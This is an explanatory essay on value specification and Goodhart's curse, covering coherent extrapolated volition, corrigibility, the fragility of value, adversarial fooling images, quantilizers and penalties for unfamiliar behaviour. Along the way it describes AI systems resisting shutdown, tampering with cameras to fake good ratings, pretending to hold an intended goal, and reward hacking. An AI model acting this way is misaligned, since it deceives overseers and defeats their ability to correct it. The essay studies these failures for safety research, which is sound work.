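Theorem 3, called Goldilocks' Law, concerns an AI that optimizes gently. The AI starts by choosing at random among the best uninformed policies. It then shifts toward policies with higher proxy scores but is penalized for moving away from where it started. A number λ sets the optimization pressure. As long as the starting policies are not all equally good, some proxy and some λ above zero will do better on average than the contemporary value, however few bits the designer can supply.

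The proof uses a proxy made of a faint copy of people's true values plus random noise. As the optimization pressure rises from zero, the expected true value initially rises at a rate proportional to the strength of the copy and to how much the starting policies differ in true value. The theorem doesn't give the size of the gain, which could be tiny, or the point at which to stop. It shows only that a suitable proxy exists, and a designer's actual proxy may have errors that are nothing like independent noise.

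### What would count as complete?

A goal can include everything people value and still be disastrous, as the earlier example with four goods shows. An optimizer has 100 units to divide among the goods, and true utility is the sum of the logarithms of the four amounts. The starting amounts are 10, 10, 40 and 40 units, which give a true utility of 12.0. The table shows the result of maximizing each of five goals.

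| Goal | Resulting amounts of the four goods | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| All four goods, with logarithms | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 12.9 |
| The same, but the last two goods have a tenth of their proper weight | 45.5, 45.5, 4.5, 4.5 | 10.7 |
| All four goods and four things nobody wants, with logarithms | 12.5, 12.5, 12.5, 12.5 | 10.1 |
| All four goods as a plain sum, with 1 percent too much weight on the first | 100, 0, 0, 0 | no lower limit |
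| Only the first two goods, with logarithms | 50, 50, 0, 0 | no lower limit |

The fourth goal is complete in that it counts every good, and its weights are almost exactly right. It still fails as badly as the goal that omits two goods, because it treats a unit of one good as a full replacement for a unit of another. Large errors in the weights do limited harm when the goal has the right diminishing returns, and so does padding the list with worthless items, although both leave people worse off than at the start. Complete values therefore have to include, at least roughly, how the values trade off against one another. Arbital's phrase "full coverage" suggests a list of contents, but a list alone would not be enough.

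Yudkowsky (2004) argued against short lists of values in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He imagined human psychology as a sum of 245 components, labeled U1 to U245. A programmer who gave an AI ten commandments might at best transfer rough versions of the first ten. The AI would then completely disregard the other 235, and might keep people from harm at the cost of their liberty.

### Pointing at values instead of listing them

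His alternative was to have the AI work out what people want. He used "volition" to mean what somebody would choose with better knowledge. If Fred asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, then his volition is for box B. Coherent extrapolated volition applies the same idea to humanity. The AI predicts what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wished they were and had grown up further together. It acts only where these wishes agree.

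Nobody has to list U1 to U245 under this proposal. Everything people care about, including their arguments about morality, comes from human minds, so an accurate prediction of those minds would include all of it. The AI also learns most of what it knows about values after its designers have finished, which the model in Theorem 1 does not allow.

Yudkowsky called the proposal an "initial dynamic", meaning a process for finding out what to build. Humanity's extrapolated wishes could replace it with a different design or shut it down. He concluded that the programmers would have to try their best but would not have to get the process exactly right the first time. He also wanted agreement to be easier to block than to create, and the process to need less confidence to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to predict, he thought a young AI should call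 a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

He admitted how unfinished all this was and said the essay was out of date two days after he wrote it.

Goodhart's curse is a problem for this approach too. In Arbital's notation, coherent extrapolated volition is a way of defining T, the AI's formal target. A powerful search will still favor any option that T overrates compared with V, which is what people truly value.

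The built-in corrections help only if the flawed process can detect its own flaw. Suppose the designers define "knew more" in a way that gives cravings too much influence. The simulated people who judge the definition would then have the same distorted cravings and might well approve of it. The shutdown rule wouldn't help either, because it applies when the answer is chaotic, and a badly defined process can give a clear answer.

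Designers might make the AI cautious wherever it is unsure what T requires. This protection ends once the AI has learned what T requires, as in Arbital's brain-scan example. Even before then, a wide search will tend to find options where the AI underestimates its uncertainty. If the uncertainty can never be resolved, the AI can't learn anything about T, so it has no reason to react when people shout at it to stop. An AI cautious enough to be safe everywhere may never act. Its programmers would then be tempted to switch off the caution in cases that looked safe, and the search would exploit mistakes in their definition of "looked safe".

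A pointer may still be much better than a list, because its definition is short enough for people to inspect. It is unknown whether small errors in that definition lead to small losses or total ones.

### Could an AI manage with admitted ignorance?

Armstrong (2019) argues in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* that an AI could manage with much less than complete values if it knew how its goal was likely to be wrong. In his example, a robot has to cross a room containing a baby and some vases to reach a flag. If its owners penalize only running over babies, it swerves around the baby and crushes the vases. Armstrong proposes that the robot treat the penalty as an example of what its owners care about. From a few labeled objects, it might estimate that people value about one in six of the unknown objects, and choose a path that crushes fewer of them.

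The robot could even correct for its owners' overconfidence. Suppose people value one object in three, but first say one in twelve, then one in nine after some accidents, and finally one in six. A robot that notices the repeated underestimates can go straight to one in three.

In a comment on the post, the researcher Wei Dai objected that an AI whose uncertainty never ends would waste enormous resources on things that people might have valued but don't. He added that if people could shut it down before this happened, their safety would come mostly from that ability. Armstrong saw the waste as a known drawback that could be worth accepting to avoid a likely disaster.

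Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, replied to Armstrong in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, asking why a mixture of wrong goals should be safer than one wrong goal. Averaging several imperfect proxies produces another imperfect proxy. The average may withstand more optimization before it fails, but Demski saw no reason to expect it to withstand unlimited optimization.

He also pointed out that an AI could include the true goal among its candidates and still sacrifice it. Suppose an AI gives ten candidate goals a weight of 10 percent each, and one of them is correct. A plan that raises the other nine by one unit each and lowers the correct one by eight units increases the weighted average by 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, so the AI adopts it. Demski calculated that, in the worst case, the correct goal needs a weight of more than one half to guarantee that the AI gives it any consideration.

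Armstrong answered that this holds only if the true goal is roughly linear in resources. If losing some key good is catastrophic under the true goal, the loss counts so heavily in the average that the AI avoids it. He suggested using a "smoothmin" of all the features that might matter, which depends mostly on the feature that scores lowest. The table of four goods supports him, since padding the goal with four worthless items wasted half the resources but kept every real good at 12.5 units.

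Armstrong's answer makes the weights much less important but still requires the list. If a good is missing from every candidate goal, uncertainty among the candidates won't protect it. The method therefore assumes that the truth is among the candidates, which statisticians call realizability. Demski thinks this assumption is unrealistic, partly because people may not have a single true utility function. Armstrong agreed that his method needs the assumption and hoped to satisfy it by building the set of candidates from a process that defines human preferences, which makes the set another kind of pointer. The two agreed that this sort of information can reduce Goodhart's problem but left open whether it can eliminate the problem.

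The AI's prior, meaning its initial beliefs about how its proxy might be wrong, also matters most where designers have the least data. *AISC team report*, by a group at the research program AI Safety Camp, observes that the best-scoring actions usually lie far from the cases that data covers. The AI therefore has to rely on its prior to judge those actions.

In *All I know is Goodhart*, also from 2019, Armstrong tried to find out how little an AI needs to know. The AI knows only its proxy and that maximizing the proxy would turn out worse than some default behavior. Without the second fact, errors in the proxy are equally likely in either direction and cancel out, so the AI maximizes the proxy. Knowing that fact lets the AI rule out many possible errors. The remaining errors no longer average to zero, so the AI maximizes something other than the proxy.

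A reader replied that the AI would look for a different policy that also scores extremely high on the proxy, since knowing that one policy is bad is little evidence about the others. This is the nearest unblocked strategy problem again. To fix this, the reader suggested assuming that every policy scoring too high on the proxy is bad, which would turn the method into a form of limited optimization.

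### Exact values or a correctable AI

By 2022, Yudkowsky had come to think complete values out of reach for a first attempt. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect disaster, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, separates two approaches that he thought people confused:

- A sovereign that wants exactly what people would want on reflection. It would be safe to let it optimize the future without accepting any human attempt to stop it.
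- A corrigible AI, meaning one that lets people correct it or shut it down. It would not want exactly what people want, but would somehow still not take over.

Yudkowsky considers the sovereign unworkable, even if the AI is meant to learn human values, because those values are too complicated to write down or teach on the first try. He considers corrigibility somewhat less hopeless, but he objects that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to avoid being shut down, since "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead". He compares training an AI to accept shutdown anyway to training a system that understands arithmetic to answer that 222 + 222 = 555. The training might hold for familiar sums and then fail on new ones.

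The sovereign needs exact values because it has no other safeguard. People can repair gaps in a corrigible AI's goal if they notice them before the damage is permanent. So even Yudkowsky, who did most to develop the argument for complete values, treats them as necessary only for a sovereign. He also doesn't regard them as sufficient in practice. Training an AI on an exactly correct goal does not ensure that the AI adopts it, just as evolution selected humans for reproduction without making them care about it above all else.

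Recent work in complexity theory supports a similar preference with a different argument. In *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, Nayebi summarizes two papers written for AAAI 2026. The first models alignment as people and AIs exchanging messages until they roughly agree about a set of objectives. Even if the participants are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power, the number of bits they must exchange in the worst case grows in proportion to the number of objectives. It also grows with the square of the number of participants, or only in proportion to that number if the AIs don't need to agree with one another. Nayebi concludes that aligning an AI with "all human values" is intractable.

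The bound doesn't show this without a further assumption. Under proportional growth, agreeing on Yudkowsky's 245 components would take about 25 times as much effort as agreeing on ten, which is a lot more but hardly impossible. The effort becomes astronomical if the number of objectives does. Nayebi's illustration uses a separate objective for every possible state of the world, which resembles Marklund and colleagues' assumption that every outcome has its own unrelated value. In both cases, the impossibly large numbers come from assuming that human judgments have almost no common structure.

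Nayebi finds that the number of states an objective depends on is another barrier. For participants with limited computing power, the work required can grow exponentially when rare events matter. This barrier exists whether there is one objective or hundreds, so it is a problem for any goal that has to be right in every rare case. Nayebi advises concentrating on the situations where mistakes would be most dangerous.

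The second paper proposes a small target for those situations. The AI has five goals in order of priority: to defer to people, keep its off switch working, tell the truth, avoid large impacts and, last, do its task. It may never trade any amount of a higher goal for any amount of a lower one. Nayebi proves that, in a mathematical model of an AI with an off switch, the best policy under these priorities is corrigible, and that moderate errors in learning or planning raise the chance of failure only gradually.

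A reader objected that an AI with strict priorities and an uncertain view of the future would never get past its first priority, because some action could always make deference slightly more likely. Nayebi replied that the four safety goals test only the next step, so the AI can pass without predicting the distant future. The reader accepted that the mathematics works on those terms, but said the remaining challenge is to build an actual AI that is so shortsighted about its safety goals.

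## Can values learned from data be complete enough?

Developers of modern AI systems train models on enormous amounts of human writing and on people's judgments of particular answers, instead of listing human values. The models learn a great deal that nobody spelled out. If values can be learned the same way, an AI's goal might include everything important even though nobody could have written it down. The half gigabyte in the worked example of Marklund and colleagues' bound would also seem less daunting, since a large language model learns from far more text than that, although most of that text has little to do with values.

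### Forgetting the nose

Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* imagines minds that have almost all of human value but lack one part. A mind without boredom might replay a single, highly optimized experience forever. Another might want the feelings people enjoy without caring whether they refer to anything real, so it would feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend when it had done neither. Yudkowsky claimed that more than one such loss would by itself destroy all value, though not that every one would.

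He expected some readers to reply that any intelligent mind would get bored. He answered that an efficient optimizer explores only as long as exploring is useful, then repeats the best thing it has found. Humans want novelty for its own sake because of the particular way they evolved.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects that these examples show only that value "is not resilient to having components of it moved to zero". By the same reasoning, human faces are fragile, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a face. But programs that learn to draw faces from photographs don't leave out the nose. Grace showed eight unselected computer-generated faces, and all of them looked normal, though she had once seen one made of neon green goo. A child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose, and she thinks a person writing down human values from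 memory might leave out boredom in the same way.

Grace also argues that an AI doesn't need to have one exact set of values. People would probably still differ in their values after long reflection, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. If an AI's values fell within that range, a future it controlled might be no worse, from any one person's point of view, than a future controlled by other people. She can't think of a slight difference in values that would be a catastrophe. A slightly different concept of justice doesn't sound like one, for example, and neither does caring a little more about satisfaction than about joy.

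### Small errors on average and small errors everywhere

Whether small errors are safe depends on how they are distributed. Suppose a learned goal scores every option within 2 points of its true value, on a scale from 0 to 100. An optimizer that takes the highest-scoring option will lose at most 4 points compared with the best one, because the goal can overrate the chosen option by at most 2 points and underrate the best option by at most 2. In general, if no error is larger than ε, the loss is at most 2ε, however hard the system searches. If an AI's errors are bounded like this, Grace is right and the AI's values are not fragile.

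Training doesn't guarantee errors like this, because it only makes the error small on average over examples like those in the training data. Suppose instead that a learned goal scores all but one of a million options correctly, and gives the last one, which is worthless, 101 points. The average error is only about 0.0001 points, and a test on 10,000 randomly chosen options would miss the mistake 99 percent of the time. A system that picked the highest-scoring of 100 random options would choose the worthless one about once in 10,000 times, while a system that searched all million would choose it every time.

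Low training error therefore does not guarantee a good result after strong optimization. That would require something more, such as a limit on the error for every option the search can reach. Grace expects more data to bring an AI's values closer to human values, and on average it should, but it reduces the errors that matter here only if it covers the options a powerful search would find.

Some errors would remain no matter how much data of the same kind people collected. Suppose people train an AI by rating outcomes they see through cameras. If the AI tampers with the cameras, it can produce the same pictures that doing the job would, and people will give it the same high rating. A goal learned from these ratings would work in ordinary situations and go badly wrong in this one. It would also leave out a whole component of value, the difference between things going well and things appearing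 to go well. Yudkowsky describes a very similar omission in a mind that wants the feeling of discovery without the discovery. Learning from data makes such omissions likely wherever the data can't show the difference.

### Typical faces and highest-scoring faces

Critics of the face analogy also say that it compares the wrong things. A program that generates faces learns to produce images like the ones in its training set, and it doesn't search for the most face-like image possible. An optimizer is more like a classifier, which scores how much an image looks like a face, combined with a search for the image that scores highest.

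Imitation also can't easily produce results better than its examples. People want powerful AI partly for things that nobody has managed to do, such as preventing all diseases, so there are no successes to copy. To go beyond its examples, a system needs a way to judge new plans, and searching for the plans it rates highest tends to select ones it has overrated. An AI could combine imitation with search by looking for good plans only among fairly typical ones. That might work well, but it would be a form of limited optimization.

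### Images that maximize a classifier's score

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, ran this kind of search on image classifiers. Their program altered images at random and kept a new image whenever the classifier scored it higher for some category than any earlier one. One version changed each pixel separately. Another drew regular patterns, using a method people had already used to breed recognizable pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. The researchers had hoped their images would be recognizable too.

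The program soon found images that looked nothing like digits but that a classifier of handwritten digits labeled as particular digits with a median confidence of 99.99 percent. With AlexNet, which classifies 1,000 kinds of object, the patterns reached a median confidence of 88 percent. Images made by changing pixels separately reached a median of only 22 percent, though they passed 99 percent for 45 of the categories.

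Many of the patterns contained some features of the object. An image labeled as a baseball had red stitching on a white background, and one labeled as a remote control had a grid of buttons. AlexNet had only needed to learn what distinguishes a baseball from other things, so the search produced those features and left out the rest of the ball. Adding copies of a feature often raised the score slightly. Although AlexNet had learned from 1.3 million photographs, the images it scored highest were missing much more than one feature of the object.

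*SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) repeated these experiments on AlexNet and two later classifiers, and added a simpler search, also called SPOOF. The search starts with a black image, changes one randomly chosen color value at a time, and keeps the change if the classifier's confidence goes up. The table gives the median confidence for the intended category. In the longer searches, the program tried 50,000 images per category, while the original experiments used 2,000 for patterns and 8,000 for separate pixels.

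| Search method | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, original length | 91% | 52% | 79% |
| Patterns, longer search | 99% | 82% | 92% |
| Separate pixels, original length | 26% | 29% | 95% |
| Separate pixels, longer search | 99.9% | 80% | 99% |
| SPOOF | 97% | 98% | 99.6% |

A longer search found images that fooled AlexNet, which had seemed resistant to changes in separate pixels. ViT-B/16, the newest of the three designs, was the easiest to fool this way. SPOOF's images were almost entirely black, with fewer than 4 percent of their pixels changed. In these classifiers, better performance on ordinary photographs did not make the images they scored highest any more sensible.

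The obvious patch is to retrain the classifier with the fooling images in a category of their own. Nguyen and colleagues did this 15 times with the digit classifier, and each time their program found new images that fooled it. The patch worked much better on AlexNet, where the median confidence dropped from 88 to 12 percent. The retrained network also recognized 45 of 70 pictures from a separate collection as computer-drawn patterns, so it had learned something more general than a list of banned images. Gupta and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 in a similar way, which cut the median confidence for the separate-pixel search from 80 to 3 percent. But SPOOF still reached 99.7 percent on its retrained version of ResNet-50 when allowed three times as many steps.

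Combining classifiers did not solve the problem either. Nguyen and colleagues averaged the scores of three different networks, and their program still found images that scored at least 90 percent confidence in 231 of the 1,000 categories. This is a small example of Demski's worry that a mixture of imperfect goals is another imperfect goal.

Their main explanation was that a classifier learns only the boundaries between categories. These boundaries divide the space of all possible images, including vast regions that contain no natural images, and the classifier can be extremely confident in those regions. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) starts from real pictures and alters them until the objects dissolve into colored noise, while the classifier keeps giving the original label with nearly 100 percent confidence. A model that also learned how likely an image is to occur could discount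 such cases, but it would then favor typical images as well as high scores.

### How much do more robust models help?

In adversarial training, developers train a classifier to resist small, deliberate changes to its inputs. They look for the small change to each image that causes the greatest error, then teach the network to classify the changed image correctly. The change is usually too small for a person to notice.

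This makes a large difference to the images a search produces. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) searched for images that a robust classifier would score highly for a chosen category, and got varied images that people could recognize. The classifier they used for everyday objects was right only 45 percent of the time. So a concept can be far from perfect and still lead a search to something sensible, which supports Grace's view.

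However, the search began from a random image with the same overall statistics as real pictures of the category, and it had to stay within a fixed distance of that starting point, so the experiment doesn't show which of all possible images such a classifier would score highest. The resulting images also did well on only one of two standard measures of image quality. On the first, which is higher when another classifier labels the images confidently, they scored 259, against 233 for BigGAN, a leading image generator. On the second, which compares images with real photographs and is better when lower, they scored 36.0, against 7.4 for BigGAN. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that their method scored well on the first measure because maximizing one classifier's confidence tends to raise another's.

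Restricting the search can produce sensible images even from a network without this training. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) warns that an unrestricted search over pixels can find patterns that exploit a particular model's quirks and contain no real visual content. To avoid this, it uses a method from Fort and Whitaker's *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025), which builds each image by adding together layers at many resolutions. This pushes the search toward large shapes as well as fine detail. A network can contain a good deal of knowledge about what things look like that an unrestricted search for its highest score would not reveal.

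The most recent test suggests that robust classifiers still don't categorize images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) searched for images that two of four leading robust classifiers would confidently place in different categories. For example, one might label an image a lion and the other a race car. The search covered only images that BigGAN, an image generator, could generate. Sixty people then chose between the two labels for 1,008 images, with ten people judging each one.

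The four classifiers matched people's choices between 48.6 and 51.3 percent of the time, while the majority view of the other participants matched them at least 85 percent of the time. The classifiers' result is less bad than it sounds, because their average had to be about 50 percent. Two of them disagree about every image, so whichever label a person picks matches exactly one of the two. But the experiment found no classifier that labeled the images as people do. Such a classifier would have scored about 85 percent, leaving the other three with an average of about 38.

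A better test is how well other classifiers did on the same images. Reznik and colleagues tried 17 robust models that had played no part in the search. On average, these agreed with people 67 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent agreement between people. The models had learned much of the human concept, but a search aimed at other models' disagreements still exposed a large gap.

Robust training has therefore made the learned concept much more resistant to a limited search than it was in 2014, but a search aimed at its mistakes still finds them. Some researchers blame the data, because all of these classifiers learned from labeled still pictures. A model that can also touch things, hear them and see what happens when it moves them could plausibly acquire a concept much closer to the human one. But people would find it much harder to check whether a strange plan for the world is good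 than to check an image of a cat by looking at it.

### Knowing what people value

Language models have made Grace's objection more persuasive. A current model will explain, if asked, why paralyzing people's faces isn't a good way to make them smile. Some people conclude that early writers on alignment were wrong to expect AI to become dangerous before it could learn an accurate model of human values. Others say those writers always claimed that the AI would know what people valued but wouldn't care.

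Both accounts have some support. In 2008, Yudkowsky argued that labeled pictures leave open which category a machine learns. Models trained on a wide range of human writing have largely overcome this learning difficulty in ordinary cases, which counts against the more pessimistic expectations. But *Value is Fragile* is about what an AI's goal contains. It argues that human values "will not appear from nowhere to rebuke and revoke" the goal of a paperclip maximizer, so a maximizer that understood ethics perfectly would still make paperclips. METR's tests of o3 showed, on a small scale, the same gap between knowing what people want and caring about it.

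An AI's knowledge of human values helps only if it shapes the AI's goal. Training may make this happen without any special effort, since developers reward models for acting as people want. Grace notes that training could fail badly if it produced a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the intended goal. Its real goal could be almost anything, and the example of faces wouldn't help predict it, because the error wouldn't come from imperfect learning. If developers can avoid this, she thinks the remaining difference between the AI's goal and human values may well be very small.

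Developers could also use a model's understanding directly, by asking it to rate plans and having another system search for the highest-rated one. The model then has the same role as the classifier, and Goodhart's curse applies to its ratings. Larger reward models held up better under optimization in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so a model that understands people well should allow more optimization before things go wrong. But we can't learn how much more from ordinary conversations, for the same reason that we couldn't have discovered SPOOF's nearly black images by looking at ordinary photographs.

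Data also can't supply judgments that nobody has made. People haven't finished reflecting on some questions that complete values would have to answer. For example, they disagree about whether creating additional happy people makes the world better. A model trained on their writing could describe this disagreement accurately and still be unable to predict how further reflection would resolve it. The question matters little to a system that writes software, but a world-optimizer would have to act on some answer.

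### Having values without maximizing them

An AI might also have learned values without searching for whatever its evaluation rates highest. Someone who values honesty usually tells the truth and doesn't look for the act that would make them feel as honest as possible. An AI whose values worked this way might never encounter the strange options that its evaluation overrates.

Grace makes a related case with what she calls "weak pseudo-agents", systems that make some result much more likely but don't take every opportunity to bring it about. As an extreme example, she imagines a robot built from a huge number of reflexes, such as "if body is in hallway, move North". It could tidy a house reliably without looking for new ways to make houses tidy. A more sophisticated system might behave like somebody trying to make Walmart profitable. It would make strategic plans and forecasts, but it wouldn't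 invent technology to manipulate everybody's brains, because that isn't part of the pattern of behavior it learned.

She expects the market to favor such systems to some degree. If maximizers do damage whenever their goals are slightly wrong, their users will suffer some of it and have a reason to prefer something more predictable. She notes that employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who help the company succeed in unforeseen ways.

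Grace doubts that an AI with inconsistent preferences would reliably turn into a maximizer. A common argument holds that it would, because it would have a reason to make itself more consistent. Grace accepts that there is some pressure to do this, but doubts that it reliably produces a maximizer. Suppose an AI prefers apples to bananas, treats bananas and oranges as equal, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it fixes one inconsistency by treating oranges and pears as equal, its preferences are still circular, because it still prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples.

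On this view, how fragile values are depends on the system that uses them. The same flawed learned values might be good enough for a system that acts in familiar ways but disastrous for a world-optimizer. People may also be able to correct the mistakes if the AI gains influence slowly.

The main objection concerns difficult tasks. A system can drive a car across town by doing what drivers normally do. But to reliably achieve something that all of humanity has failed to achieve, it must find a method nobody has used, and many of the possible methods would involve acquiring resources or manipulating people. Competition can also make tasks harder. Once one political party has an AI that places election advertisements very effectively, the other party needs an AI that can beat it.

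The objection shows that very capable systems will have to search beyond familiar options, but it doesn't show that they must look for the highest-scoring option. Someone developing a vaccine needs one that works and is safe, which is a much weaker requirement than getting the highest possible score on some measure. But the further a system has to search for a plan that works, the more likely it is to find one that its learned values wrongly approve of.

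## Can a capable system avoid searching extreme options?

A rough goal might be good enough for a system that never searched extreme options. This is only useful if someone can build such a system and it can still do difficult work. Most proposed designs either make the goal easier to satisfy or limit how far the system can move from familiar behavior.

### Filling a cauldron

Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with the story of the sorcerer's apprentice. Somebody tells an AI to fill a cauldron, which takes four buckets of water, and the AI floods the workshop. In the simplest version, the AI's score rises with the amount of water, so 4,000 buckets score higher than four. An obvious fix is to cap the score, giving the AI 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets and 0 otherwise, so that extra water earns nothing.

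But the AI can't be certain that the cauldron will be full. Its equipment might fail, or somebody might take water out. Suppose that pouring in four buckets gives it a 99.9 percent chance of success, and building copies of itself that keep refilling the cauldron raises the chance to 99.99 percent. An AI that maximizes its expected score will build the copies. Arbital's *Mild optimization* makes the general point that if every plan can be improved slightly by spending a little more energy, a maximizer has a reason to use all the energy it can get.

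A more promising repair is a satisficer, which accepts any plan that is good enough. It might accept any plan with at least a 95 percent chance of filling the cauldron, so it has no reason to prefer a 99.99 percent chance to a 99.9 percent chance. Using four buckets of water would meet that threshold, but so would flooding the workshop. The threshold determines which plans are acceptable, but something else, such as the order in which the AI thinks of them, has to determine which one it carries out.

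For a satisficer tasked with filling a cauldron, one acceptable plan is to build a maximizer that fills it. Arbital calls satisficing "reflectively consistent" but not "reflectively stable", because a satisficer may find it acceptable to remain one, but may find it equally acceptable to turn itself into something more dangerous.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer in a paper for a 2016 workshop. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution, which gives every possible action a probability, such as the probability that a person would take it. It ranks the actions by expected score and keeps the highest-scoring ones that together make up a fraction q of the total probability. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their original probabilities. If q is 1, it imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it behaves more like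 a maximizer choosing among the actions that the base distribution includes.

The safety guarantee follows from arithmetic. The probabilities of the remaining actions add up to q, so the quantilizer divides each of them by q to make them add up to 1. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was, so expected harm can't rise by more than that factor. Suppose a person doing the job would have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would have at most a one-in-ten-thousand chance. This is true even if the score doesn't count the disaster as bad and every disastrous action ranks in the top 1 percent, so nobody needs to know in advance what the goal leaves out.

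MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports that Taylor also showed that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that keep harm this low. Arbital explains the idea with an imaginary adversary who can make any action secretly terrible, as long as the average harm under the base distribution stays small. If the AI always chose one rare action, the adversary would put all the harm there. Choosing at random from a range of good actions prevents this.

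The guarantee also makes it unlikely that a quantilizer will hand its job to a maximizer. If people would do this one time in a billion, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would do it at most one time in ten million.

Best-of-n sampling, which Gao and colleagues used in their experiments on reward models, has a similar guarantee. Picking the best of n answers can't make any answer more than n times as likely as it was under the base distribution. True quality still fell in those experiments once n was large enough, because the guarantee only limits how much worse the results can get compared with the base distribution and doesn't ensure that they improve.

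Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when the guarantee is useful. He divides the true value of an action into the score the designers wrote down and a hidden part they left out. If the hidden part can be very bad but can't be very good, quantilizing gives the best guarantee. If it can be very good but only moderately bad, either maximizing or plain imitation gives a better one. If it has no limit in either direction, only imitation gives any guarantee.

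Hidden benefits can cause trouble for a quantilizer. People sometimes do things that help enormously for reasons nobody has recorded, and these actions may offset the hidden harm in the rest of their behavior. If such an action has a low score, the quantilizer drops it and keeps the harmful behavior.

Even in the favorable case, the guarantee can allow large losses. Suppose a human demonstrator loses one point per decision on average because of the hidden part. With q = 0.1, a quantilizer might lose ten. It is then certain to do better than imitation only if it raises the written score by more than nine points.

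Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated environments with flawed scores. In one, a reinforcement learning agent controlling a hopping robot was scored for leaning forward, and it leaned so far that it fell over. In another, a pinball agent trapped the ball between two bumpers and let it bounce there indefinitely. The quantilizers, which learned from the highest-scoring human demonstrations, beat the reinforcement learning agents on the true goal in all three environments. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation on the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two environments, including pinball, the only one where the theoretical guarantee applied.

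### The limits of the base distribution

A quantilizer can select only plans in its base distribution. If one in a thousand of the plans people might try would succeed, then q = 0.001 is enough to find a successful plan, and the risk rises by a factor of at most 1,000. If only one plan in a trillion would succeed, q has to be about one in a trillion. With a base risk of one in a million, the upper bound on the risk is then far above 100 percent and guarantees nothing. The actual risk might still be low, but the guarantee is weakest on the tasks for which people would most want a powerful AI.

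Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects both satisficers and quantilizers because they reduce performance. Both restrict all of a system's planning, including the parts that were never dangerous, and the report does not expect the added safety to justify the loss. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) instead suggests quantilizers as one way forward, after finding that catastrophes remain possible even in simple models where researchers can enforce strong alignment guarantees. But it acknowledges that its results may show only that catastrophic proxies exist, and whether a large loss of performance is worth accepting depends on how likely such proxies are.

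Quantilizers are also weak under repeated use, as MIRI acknowledged when it announced the design. Suppose a disaster requires five unusual steps in a row, and a person would take each step one time in 100. People would then take all five only once in ten billion. A quantilizer that chose each step separately with q = 0.01 could take all five every time, because each step could make up the entire top 1 percent of its options.

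The designers could apply the limit to the whole course of action instead. The probability of this disaster would then be at most one in 100 million. But the quantilizer would have to do the entire job with the amount of selection it previously had for a single step.

*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizing to sequences of decisions, where an unknown penalty can depend on the situation and the action. It gives an algorithm whose running time grows only moderately with the size of the problem, so quantilizing is not fundamentally harder to compute than ordinary optimization. Designers would still need to find a safe base distribution that contains useful plans.

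### Penalties for unfamiliar behavior

Developers already use a softer version of this idea when they penalize a language model for moving away from its original behavior. But Kwa and colleagues proved that the usual form of this penalty can fail when errors are heavy-tailed.

How a system combines the penalty with the score also matters. *When to use quantilization* considers a system that adds an action's score to its familiarity and takes the action with the highest total. Such a system tends to choose the same action every time, so nothing limits the harm if that action's score is badly wrong. A quantilizer avoids this because it has to spread its choices over many actions.

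Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, found conditions under which a penalty provably works. They start with a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and a proxy that correlates with the true reward in the situations that policy encounters. In Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation, for example, a high average speed goes with short commutes until an AI stops cars on the ramp, which human drivers almost never do. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that:

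gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Both gains are relative to the base policy and measured in standard deviations. The correlation is r. χ² (chi-squared) measures how much the AI's mix of situations and actions differs from the base policy's. χ² grows especially fast when the AI often does something that the base policy rarely does.

Under this bound, a given correlation under normal behavior guarantees less as the system selects harder. For example, if a quantilizer making a single decision keeps the top tenth of the base distribution, χ² is 9. With normally distributed scores, the proxy rises by about 1.75 standard deviations, and if r is 0.9, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5. If the quantilizer keeps only the top hundredth, the proxy rises by about 2.7, but χ² is 99 and the true reward could fall by as much as 1.9.

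A weaker correlation requires a stronger penalty. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same framework.

Laidlaw and colleagues also argue that the penalty should depend on the situations an AI brings about as well as on its individual actions. Their example is an AI that controls a diabetic patient's insulin and has a financial reason to use less of it. At each moment it might give only slightly less than the base policy would, while the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. The usual penalty for language models compares only actions. This makes no difference for a chatbot in the standard training setup, but it could matter a great deal for an agent that works over many steps.

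The researchers tested both kinds of penalty. The table gives the true reward, where higher is better.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Usual penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
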